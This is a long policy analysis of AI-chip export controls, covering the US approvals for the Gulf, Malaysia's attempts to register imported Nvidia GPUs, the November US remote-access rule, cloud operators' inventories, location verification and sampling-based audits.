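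Checking each lot before the next one ships would delay deliveries. The Middle East Institute already complains of "regulatory fog" around deliveries, and chips lose value while waiting in a warehouse. A time limit would help. For example, the next lot could ship automatically if BIS raised no objection within ten working days of the check.

The July rule could still do much of this with small amendments. BIS could fill in the empty address column and require each company on the list, including the eight American ones, to hold a current registration with a UAE agency. It could also send that agency the serial numbers of chips bound for the country. Emirati officials asked for similar advance notice of sensitive goods in 2007 and 2009.

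BIS will have less to bargain with if it renews G42's approval in April without such terms. For Saudi Arabia, it could include the terms in Humain's next licence.

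## Malaysia's attempt to track AI chips

The American approvals for the Gulf left the chip records with the companies and Washington, but Malaysia's government says it wants its own. On 1 December 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister for investment, trade and industry, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026), he asked the United States to name the importers and data-center operators. Malaysia would then enter them in a registry and check whether the equipment later goes elsewhere.

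The minister's statement is striking because his government promotes the industry. Data centers in Malaysia have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By December, Malaysia had also controlled exports of these AI chips for more than 16 months.

### Permits for chips that leave

In July 2025, after pressure from Washington, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act, the country's 2010 export control law. AI chips were not on the act's list of strategic items, so the ministry used a catch-all clause that requires traders to give 30 days' notice before moving an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused.

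If a company in the state of Johor wants to send 50 AI servers to Jakarta, it must tell the ministry a month ahead what it is sending and who will receive it. Officials can look into the buyer before they decide on the permit, and customs officers at the port can compare the crates with the paperwork.

The 2010 act does not cover imports, so the company had no such dealings with the ministry when the servers arrived. It would also have none if it sold the servers to another firm in Malaysia or rented them to a customer in Shanghai, because the servers would not leave the country. The omission of imports mattered less when the concern was weapons parts made in Malaysia.

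A defendant could also dispute the term "US origin" in court. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the servers may come from a third country. The ministry clearly means to cover Nvidia's chips, but a defence lawyer could produce a certificate of origin that names Taiwan. A list of chip models would be harder to contest.

The US rule of January 2026 opened a way to sell certain AI chips to China, but it did not relax the policy on re-exports of such chips from third countries, which "remains a presumption of denial", according to the Federal Register. An application to send them from Malaysia to China is therefore an easy case for permit officers and should almost always prompt a call to the US embassy.

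### What customs has caught

In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million, or about RM735,000 each. If each held eight GPUs, a common design, the seizure included 576 GPUs. A report of an intercepted shipment worth $12.2 million followed in October. RM52.9 million is about $12.8 million at current exchange rates, so the shipment may have been the same 72 servers.

Either way, customs can recognize and stop AI servers, but no one can tell from the seizures how many got through. The October US indictment of the California server dealer alone alleged more than $300 million of servers, over 20 times the value of the June seizure.

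Seizures are also where a registry would first be useful. An officer could use a server's serial number to look up who imported it and which data center was supposed to have it. Without a registry, the officer has to ask the manufacturer, which may know only the first distributor in the chain.

### Speedmatrix and the missing law

In November, Malaysia faced new scrutiny after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's alleged ties to a suspected Chinese spy. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, was among the companies that drew attention. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes allegations that Speedmatrix may have been used to channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users.

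Johari said on 12 November that the government had no plans to investigate. If the company bought the GPUs for use in its own data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export control law extremely seriously, welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny" and would work constructively with the US government. The published remarks refer only to US law, which is understandable because Malaysian law required very little of the company.

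The allegation could mean that Speedmatrix shipped chips to China, or that it kept them in Malaysia and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. Shipping them after July 2025 without a permit would have broken Malaysian law. Providing remote access probably broke no Malaysian law, and perhaps no American law at the time. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

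Johari had a point about the law, but his answer depended on whether the chips are still in the data centers. To check, an official would have to count them and compare the total with what Speedmatrix bought, but Malaysia has no record of those purchases. The minister saw no grounds for an investigation partly because the state lacks the information that might provide them.

The government's tone changed within a week, after Washington announced new restrictions. On 18 November Johari said Malaysia was looking into alleged re-exports. The next day his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament about a review under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review is meant to establish whether chips that entered or passed through Malaysia went on to other countries, and whether the shipments complied with local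 law. Customs and other enforcement agencies will help.

This does not strictly contradict what Johari said about Speedmatrix, since the review concerns chips that left Malaysia. But without a record of arrivals, the reviewers can only examine exports that had permits and follow up on tips about exports that didn't have them.

### The disclosure proposal

On the day he declined to investigate Speedmatrix, Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies planning to build a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they would import. He wanted to ensure that chips under US restrictions entered the country for domestic use, not re-export.

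Compared with the eight fields of a minimum registry, the disclosures he described would cover the following:

| Registry field | In the proposal? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | No, only a number of GPUs | An inspector could count chips but not tell a swapped one from the original |
| Model | Not mentioned | 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s would look the same |
| Owner | Not mentioned | Chips that belong to a tenant would appear under the building's operator |
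| Operator | Yes | The ministry would know whom to ask |
| Site | Yes, the data center's location | Good enough to start with, though not to find a rack |
| Date of arrival | No | The ministry could not tell late deliveries from missing chips |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | A domestic sale would leave no trace |
| Scrapping | Not mentioned | Nobody would have to prove that a discarded chip was destroyed |

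Two fields out of eight is a modest start, and the number of GPUs would be a forecast. If an applicant declares 10,000 GPUs and inspectors find 9,000 two years later, the company may have bought fewer than it planned, be waiting for a delivery, or have sold 1,000 to a smuggler. Inspectors cannot tell which from the application form, but they could from an import record.

Many applicants will not know how many GPUs their data centers will contain. Some data-center companies provide only the building, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own servers. Such a company may apply for approval before it has signed its first tenant.

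The proposal also targets new applicants. Malaysia has already approved 117 data-center projects, some operating and others under construction. A law that applied only to later projects would leave out most of the chips now in the country.

Johari was outlining an idea, not a bill, so the law could turn out much stronger. AsiaOne's account of his remarks includes no timetable, budget or staff. By 1 December he was asking Washington for a list of importers, which suggests that he did not expect a Malaysian law to produce one soon. The easiest improvement would be to keep the application form as it is and also require whoever brings an AI server into the country to report its serial numbers and destination within, say, two weeks. That rule would cover tenants and resellers as well as landlords.

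### The American rule of 19 November

The new US restrictions took effect a week after Johari's announcement, under an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public can still comment on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Malaysian officials have been asking the US embassy and trade representatives what the rule means, but the people answering may not have drafted it.

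The part aimed at Malaysia requires a US licence to send advanced AI chips there or to Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

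The requirement also covers transfers within a country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that wants to sell controlled servers to a firm in Johor now needs permission from the US government, but not from Malaysia's. If companies comply, the United States will build up records of sales within Malaysia that the Malaysian government does not have.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transaction is reported. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must make the report. A server maker that ships a rack to a Microsoft data center in Johor must therefore report it, unless Microsoft is itself the exporter. These reports show what a supplier delivered, but they don't show whether the rack is still there two years later.

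They still exceed what the US government requires in the UAE, where the July rule exempted the same American cloud companies without requiring any reports. The difference is hard to justify on accounting grounds, because neither country has a registry.

The other main control applies worldwide and concerns who uses the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if that firm had no part in the original sale.

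Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari's ministry intended to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The deadline applies whether or not operators have been told, so waiting for an official letter leaves them less time to obtain a licence.

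BIS and the law firms do not fully agree on whether US export controls barred data centers from serving Chinese customers remotely before this rule. Wiley says they did not. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion might now hesitate to tell any government, including Malaysia's, whom it was serving last year.

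### How many chips are 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS sets the limit for Chinese customers at a total processing performance (TPP, the US measure of computing power) of 12,000,000, added up over all the chips involved. Dividing the limit by the TPP of each model gives the largest number that a data center can devote to these customers without a licence:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips within the limit |
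|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 759 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |

(The B200 figure multiplies Nvidia's stated speed of 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second by eight.)

For H100s, the limit equals about $24 million of hardware at 2025 prices. That hardware would draw less than a megawatt, so satellites could easily miss an operation well over the limit. If the 72 servers that customs seized in June held H100s, they would be below the limit.

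The rule applies worldwide, but its limit covers each data center, or each group of "linked" data centers that share resources and work as a unified whole, rather than the worldwide total. If all 117 Malaysian projects were running and none were linked, they could together offer Chinese companies about 89,000 H100s without any of them exceeding the limit. That is an extreme case, and most non-American operators would need a licence to bring the chips into Malaysia. But the amount of computing power the rule lets Chinese companies use depends heavily on the definition of "linked", and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites.

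A hardware registry would settle some cases straight away. A stand-alone data center with 500 H100s has a total of 7.9 million TPP, so it cannot break the limit, whoever its customers are. Officials could leave such sites alone and ask the larger ones for customer records. This works only if the registry includes the model of each chip, because 500 B200s have a total of 18 million TPP. Johari's proposal did not mention recording chip models.

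Oversight of the larger sites requires records of how chips are used, as well as a count of them. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 GPUs in Johor for that purpose without a licence. If it used them to train a language model at night, the register of chips would not show it.

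### The list that Johari wants

CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports Johari's complaint that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. His request to Washington for the importers' names is sensible, and Emirati officials once made a similar one.

The United States can help more with future shipments than with past ones. Since 19 November, BIS should be learning about most lawful deliveries to Malaysia from licence applications and suppliers' reports. Before then, ordinary Malaysian buyers generally needed no licence, so BIS had much less reason to know who they were. US customs filings also don't cover the many AI servers that go to Malaysia directly from factories in Asia. Nvidia and the server makers probably have a better list of past buyers than the US government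 does.

Another obstacle is that US export control law keeps licence information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Helping Malaysia catch smugglers would seem to qualify, but US officials may want to know who in Kuala Lumpur would see the information, since it would reveal competing companies' purchases and perhaps the targets of open investigations.

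Even a perfect American list would show only who bought the chips at the time of sale. Malaysia would still have to find out where the chips are now, and smugglers who used false end-user papers would be listed under their false names. Those entries could be the most useful to investigators. If the list shows that 400 chips went to a company in Penang, and there is no data center at its address, investigators could start by looking into that company.

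### What Malaysia could learn from its own files

"We do not even know" is true of the trade ministry, but less true of the Malaysian state as a whole. Its agencies and utilities ought to hold several pieces of the answer as part of their normal work:

| Who | What they ought to have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ministry and its investment agency | Developer, site and planned spending for approved projects | Chips actually installed |
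| Customs | Importer, date and declared value of each shipment | Serial numbers and often the chip model |
| Strategic trade permit office | Exports for which someone requested a permit | Arrivals, domestic sales and smuggling |
| Electricity suppliers | Size of each connection and monthly consumption | Who owns the servers |
| Data-center operators and their tenants | Serial numbers, racks and customers | Nothing much, but they have no duty to share it |

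Customs declarations, which importers are required to file, are the obvious place to begin. Servers worth hundreds of thousands of ringgit each stand out from ordinary office equipment, even under a broad tariff heading. A clerk could sort two years of declarations by value per unit and produce a rough list of importers in a few weeks. Without waiting for the US government, Johari would have the names of most importers who declared honestly, though the list would miss any who declared a false value.

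Electricity records provide a check on what the companies report. Running 10,000 H100s takes roughly 10 megawatts, so an operator that claims to have that many in a data center drawing only four megawatts should explain the difference. Perhaps half the servers have not been installed yet. The check works less well for buildings that also house ordinary servers.

The ministry could collect much of the remaining information by post. It already plans to write to all 117 projects about the American rule, and it could enclose a one-page form for reporting the model, serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip on site. The UAE's nuclear regulator also began with letters, but it had legal authority. Until parliament passes a law, Malaysia's ministry would have to rely on goodwill or on any conditions it has attached to investment incentives.

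The government has not said how many officers would do this work. Sim's review draws on customs and other enforcement agencies, whose staff already search for many other goods. A few people could collect 117 forms, but visiting the sites and checking the answers would require an inspectorate. Malaysia has some of the experience it needs. Its strategic trade office has issued permits since the 2010 act came into force, and its safeguards authority improved its own accounting through the COMPASS programme.

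### What the government and the industry want

Despite his objections, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips that US companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

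None of the changes in BIS's summary of the November rule matches the condition Anwar described. The rule's data-center licence requirements apply to chips entering Malaysia. Another part of the rule affects factories that make or package chips, by tightening the checks on whose designs they handle. Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation, or he may have confused it with the rule. The confusion matters because a registry concerns data centers, which a dispute about factories could easily overshadow.

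Jobs are one reason it might. On 6 December Anwar said he had told Johari and the second finance minister to ask chip manufacturers about the effect of the restrictions, since tens of thousands of workers could be affected (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). A factory that packages chips employs far more people than a data center that uses them.

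The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that as soon as the rule took effect, industry leaders and economists called for clearer guidance and help with the cost. Their requests are reasonable because an operator now has to find out who ultimately owns each of its large customers, decide whether its buildings count as linked, and possibly apply for a licence by February, while American competitors nearby can import new chips without one.

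That imbalance could make Malaysian and Singaporean operators more willing to accept a national registry than they would have been a year ago. They need to convince BIS that their chips will stay where they are, and a government-checked inventory is better evidence than their own assurances. Malaysia's strategic trade permits reportedly helped its aircraft repair companies in the same way. American hyperscalers have less to gain from a registry because they are already exempt.

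Chinese customers and investors will probably like the idea least. Anwar has worked to keep them, and a complete register would make it easier for the US government to see where they operate. Malaysia could limit the damage by recording hardware and owners but leaving out customers, at least at first. The register would still show whether chips have left the country without a permit, which is what Malaysian law covers.

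Malaysia risks losing exports as well as access to chips. BIS says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider responses that include import restrictions. Anwar put Malaysia's exports to the United States at RM100 billion, about $24 billion. Restrictions on even a small part of that trade would cost far more than a registry. A minister who has told parliament he doesn't know who imports the chips would find it hard to argue that Malaysia had been vigilant.

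### The other four countries

Singapore, which has the strongest administration of the five, is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Anwar has discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hopes to raise them with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto. He wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position, which he thinks would strengthen its members' arguments.

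Thailand has a list of companies that trade in dual-use goods, but this falls far short of a list of chips. There is little public evidence that Indonesia or Brazil is building a chip registry. Brazil is outside ASEAN, so a common Southeast Asian position would not help it.

Singapore and Malaysia would gain more from a shared record of AI chips than from a joint complaint. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and its subsidiary is in Malaysia, so neither government can follow the company's chips alone. The two could borrow double reporting from nuclear accounting. Singapore could tell Malaysia the serial numbers of AI servers leaving for Johor, and Malaysia could confirm that they arrived. Officials in both countries would then notice within days if a truck went missing, without help from BIS.

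Shared records might also give the five countries something to offer Washington. BIS's summary of the rule explains how the United States can add a country to the list but gives no test for removing one. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so Malaysia could propose a test before then. For example, it could suggest that BIS drop the licence requirement for any country whose registry lets American inspectors find 299 of 300 randomly chosen chips two years in a row.

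## Relying on cloud companies' own hardware records

Malaysia's trade ministry does not know who imports AI chips, but the companies that run the chips already keep inventories of them. A host state with few inspectors could save years of work by building its registry from these records, but it would be trusting the firms it is supposed to check.

### From the loading dock to the shredder

Large cloud companies publish only outlines of how they track equipment. According to its security documentation, Google uses barcodes and asset tags to track each item from purchase to destruction, and metal detectors and cameras to guard against unauthorized removals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it keeps a central inventory of each asset's owner, location, status and maintenance.

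A server's record typically begins before the server arrives, when its maker sends a list of the serial numbers in the shipment. Staff at the loading dock scan the crates against that list. They scan each server again when they install it, which records its hall, rack and position in the rack. Once the server is running, software reads the serial numbers of its parts. Automated health reports then provide temperatures, power draw and errors around the clock, and a server that stops reporting gets a repair ticket.

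The health reports are probably the most useful part for a regulator. Anyone with a password can keep a stolen server listed in a database for years, but faking its temperature readings every few minutes takes more effort. The reports also reveal honest mistakes. If a technician replaces a failed GPU and forgets to record the new serial number, the software should detect the unrecorded GPU soon after the server restarts.

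Cloud companies' disposal records are weak evidence that a chip was destroyed. The companies are strictest about drives, because drives hold customers' data. They erase or shred them, often following US government guidelines whose sample certificate includes the serial number, the method and the name of whoever did the work. A GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an old GPU poses little risk to customers and may leave with much less paperwork. Many parts are also reused. Microsoft reported reusing or recycling about 90 percent of its servers and components in 2024. A registry therefore needs its own proof of destruction for each chip.

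### What outside auditors test

Large cloud companies are usually certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. It requires them to keep an inventory of their assets and to clear storage media before disposing of equipment. They also commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period, often a year. The auditor might pick 25 discarded drives and ask for the certificates showing that they were wiped or destroyed. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 requires the company or its auditor to count the GPUs in a building.

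Financial auditors come closer, because servers are among a cloud company's largest assets and auditors must check that they exist. But auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors. At 2025 prices, 350 missing H100-equivalents are worth about $11 million, a negligible sum for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment.

A clean audit report is decent evidence that an operator's inventory is orderly, but the regulator would have to specify extra tests to learn anything about chips. Accountants already perform such tests as "agreed-upon procedures", in which someone else sets the tests and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion.

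### Landlords, tenants and small clouds

In a colocation site, where tenants install their own servers in locked cages, the landlord may know that a tenant draws three megawatts without knowing whether it runs H100s or ordinary processors. But the landlord usually keeps records of deliveries, who entered, and each tenant's power use. A chip law should require tenants to list their chips, and landlords to name their tenants and hand over these records. If the duty falls on the landlord alone, as in the Malaysian minister's outline, the landlord will have to rely on what its tenants choose to tell it.

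Small cloud firms that rent out GPUs, often called neoclouds, vary more in how they track their hardware. Some have excellent software, while others may use a spreadsheet. Neoclouds often borrow against their chips, as the American company CoreWeave has done on a large scale. A careful lender wants a list of its collateral, and a neocloud that secretly sold its chips would be cheating the lender too. Regulators could ask for a copy of that list.

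### What chip makers can add

Nvidia can give regulators a record that doesn't depend entirely on the operator. In December 2025 it presented its fleet-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for keeping GPUs healthy. A year later, after the scandal over its chief executive, Nvidia announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for US audits. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Epoch's total includes other makers' chips.

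When Nvidia released the software, it explained that a small program on each server reads the state of the server's GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. The program cannot change anything on the server, and its source code is public. Once a day, or on request, the newer GPUs also measure their own firmware and sign the result with a key built into the chip. Nvidia checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. Operators can see all their chips on one screen, grouped by site, and download reports.

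The service is free, so a host state could require every operator to submit a monthly report at almost no cost. An operator could edit its report before submitting it, so the state should ask Nvidia directly for a copy.

Coverage has large gaps. The signed checks work only on Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. H100s can use the rest of the software, but Nvidia doesn't list the A100's generation as supported at all. The new requirement also leaves out the hyperscalers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply or what happens if they refuse. Commercial pressure may matter more than formal penalties. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official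 Nvidia partners. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers from a hub in Malaysia, complained about the new US rules but said his firm would adopt the software if that helped get its customers approved.

A signature proves which chip is replying but not where it is. The usual proposal is to time the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains this with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a signed answer. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from within 150 × t kilometers, and an operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A two-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur rules out Hong Kong,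 about 2,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add timing-based location checks with a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks would cover the world accurately. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the checks' precision at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, while the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports mandatory location checks, puts it at about 50 miles. Much of Johor's data-center cluster lies within about 30 miles of Singapore, so the checks could show that a chip there is not in China but might not show whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore.

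A determined smuggler might also beat the timing test. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract a chip's key. An impostor near the landmark could then use the key to answer as that chip. They propose recognizing each GPU by small irregularities in its hardware instead, which worked with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Even then, a chip in a crate cannot reply, and a reply from a chip in the right building does not show who is renting it.

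*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed pairing location checks with a central chip registry. This makes sense because a chip's location is suspicious only if someone has recorded where the chip should be.

### The location bill in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which is due to be included in the annual defense bill, would make some of this US law. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

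The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware, or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not rule out visits the operator can predict. The objection is fair, and the department could address it when it writes the rules.

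The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", though Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could do it, as Newsroom America reported. The audit option may be the most useful part for a host state. If the Commerce Department accepted the national chip agency's count as the audit, operators would have a reason to welcome the agency's inspectors.

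### Comparing the operator's list with other people's

Before sending anyone to a site, a regulator can compare the operator's list with the server maker's shipping list and with customs entries. Suppose an operator reports 35,000 GPUs in 4,375 servers of eight. A mismatch of 100 servers means different things depending on where it appears:

| Maker shipped | Customs recorded | Operator lists | Likely explanation |
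|---|---|---|---|
| 4,475 | 4,375 | 4,375 | 100 servers never reached the country, or entered under a false description |
| 4,475 | 4,475 | 4,375 | 100 are in a warehouse, or someone resold or smuggled them after arrival |
| 4,375 | 4,375 | 4,475 | The operator bought 100 from another local firm, or invented them |

The regulator will often need lists from two companies to compile the shipping list, because Nvidia often sells GPUs to a server maker, which knows which server each GPU went into and who bought it. Having both lists also protects against a dishonest insider at one of the companies. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accused an executive and another senior employee. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts, but they rate document checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge documents.

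Electricity records can show that a data hall is half empty, but not that a few hundred chips have been stolen. Removing 100 servers, which hold 800 GPUs, would lower this operator's power demand by just over two percent, and demand can easily vary by more than that as customers' jobs start and stop.

If a chip arrived properly but was secretly removed a year later, none of the paper records would reveal the removal, so someone has to inspect the racks to detect it.

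### How many chips to count

Inspectors can work out the size of a random sample from a formula that the IAEA also uses for nuclear containers:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of chips on the register, D is the number of missing chips that the regulator wants to be able to notice, β is the acceptable risk of noticing none of them, and n is the number of chips to check. If inspectors pick n chips out of N, each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all D escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. (It treats the missing chips as independent of one another, which makes the sample very slightly larger than necessary.)

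For a register of 35,000 chips and a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, β is 0.05:

| Missing chips (D) | Chips to check (n) |
|---|---|
| 350 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 1,030 |
| 35 | about 2,870 |
| 10 | about 9,060 |

The required sample depends mainly on the share of chips missing rather than the size of the register. A register of 350,000 chips with one percent missing still needs a sample of only about 300, which helps a small agency check a hyperscaler's records. But one percent of that register is 3,500 chips, a loss any government should take seriously.

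An agency that can check only 300 chips per visit still has a 58 percent chance of noticing when 100 are missing. If they stay missing and the agency draws a new sample every quarter, its chance rises to about 97 percent over four visits.

These figures hold only if the regulator draws the sample itself, from the complete register, and reveals it at the last moment. If one percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, so an operator with a day's warning would need to forge only about three labels. Inspectors must also be able to read genuine serial numbers, ideally from a signed reply by a running chip. They should treat a chip "away for repair" as missing until they see proof. Nobody should be able to move servers from one hall to the next ahead of the inspectors.

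The sample must also consist of individually chosen chips, because smugglers usually take whole servers. Choosing 38 servers at random and reading all eight GPUs in each would save walking and give 304 serial numbers. However, if 44 of the 4,375 servers are missing, that sample has only about a 32 percent chance of including one of them.

Auditors cannot find unregistered chips by sampling from the register, so they also pick racks at random, read the chips' serial numbers and look them up in the register. If a number is not there, the cause may be a typing error, or the chip may belong to a tenant that nobody mentioned.

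### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The worst known failure of a regulator that relied on a company's own staff involved the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the most capable regulators in the world. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve much of the certification work on its behalf to save staff and money. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

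By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without key FAA engineers knowing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 by late 2016. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who were authorized to act for the agency.

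The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four employees with delegated powers knew about the test, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees with such powers who replied had perceived undue pressure.

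A chip count is much easier to check than an aircraft design. The FAA needed rare expertise to see that MCAS was dangerous, but a graduate with a scanner can find a missing server. A small chip agency can therefore delegate more than the FAA safely could, letting operators keep the inventory, do the routine counts and even build the software.

The agency itself should draw the sample, read the chips in it, and decide whether an explanation for a missing chip is good enough. Operators should also have to report changes to how they keep their records, because the agency may not understand a system that has changed since it was approved. The people who maintain the inventory need a protected way to contact the agency without asking their manager.

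In November 2019, after the crashes, the FAA took back the job of issuing the safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It began sharing that work with Boeing again only in 2025. If an operator failed a count, a chip agency could similarly have its own staff check every new delivery for a year.

### Data centers under attack

The hardest test of operators' records so far is in the Gulf. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the 2026 war. AWS servers in both countries were still offline in late July. Just Security reported that missiles had struck Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again shortly before then. Many of those servers probably contained ordinary processors, but the same could happen to a hall full of AI chips. An Iranian video included a threat against the large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

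A server that has stopped reporting may have lost power, burned, or been removed from the site. Neither health reports nor timed signals can distinguish these cases. Inspectors may be unable to enter because the building is unsafe, the army has closed it, or more missiles are expected. The operator will want to write off the hardware quickly, and the losses could hide earlier illegal sales, as they could after any fire.

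Nuclear inspectors have faced a more dangerous version of the same problem. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA lost access and could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it kept the material in its accounts.

A chip registry should follow that example. Suppose a damaged data center had 5,000 registered chips, and inspectors eventually identify 3,200 working chips and 1,100 wrecked boards with legible serial numbers. The agency would record the 1,100 as losses in the material balance, and the other 700 would stay registered to the same owner as unresolved. Under the draft treaty, they would stay registered until someone certified their destruction, but a fire may leave nothing to certify. After a fixed period, the agency could close these entries on weaker evidence, such as photographs, a fire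 service report and the last health readings before the strike.

The registry can check an owner's report of destroyed chips against the claim the owner filed with its insurer. An owner that claims for 5,000 chips but reports only 4,300 destroyed would need to explain the difference. Ordinary property policies often exclude war damage, however, so there may be no claim to compare.

The agency should also send Nvidia the serial numbers of all written-off and unresolved chips. If Nvidia later receives a request for a signed check on one of these chips, or receives the chip for repair, it could alert the agency. Owners may also want to move surviving servers abroad quickly. It would be better to give them an emergency permit to move the servers first and report the serial numbers within two weeks, since they would likely break a stricter rule.

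### What operators object to

Cloud companies promise their customers secrecy, and a bank or ministry may not want anyone to know where it rents computing power. Leaving customers out of the registry avoids most of this problem. Smaller firms also have a harder time defending this secrecy now. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires lists of neoclouds' customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates GPUs. But a government, unlike a supplier, might be investigating those customers, so a regulator that needs their names should have to justify each request.

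Security is a more serious concern. A national list showing which hall holds 10,000 Blackwell chips would interest thieves and, in the Gulf, Iran's missile forces. Satellite images already show large buildings but not what is inside them. The agency could hold the serial numbers and sites while the operator keeps the rack positions. Each month the operator would give the agency a cryptographic hash of the full list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. When inspectors visit, the operator would show them the list, and they would use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it since.

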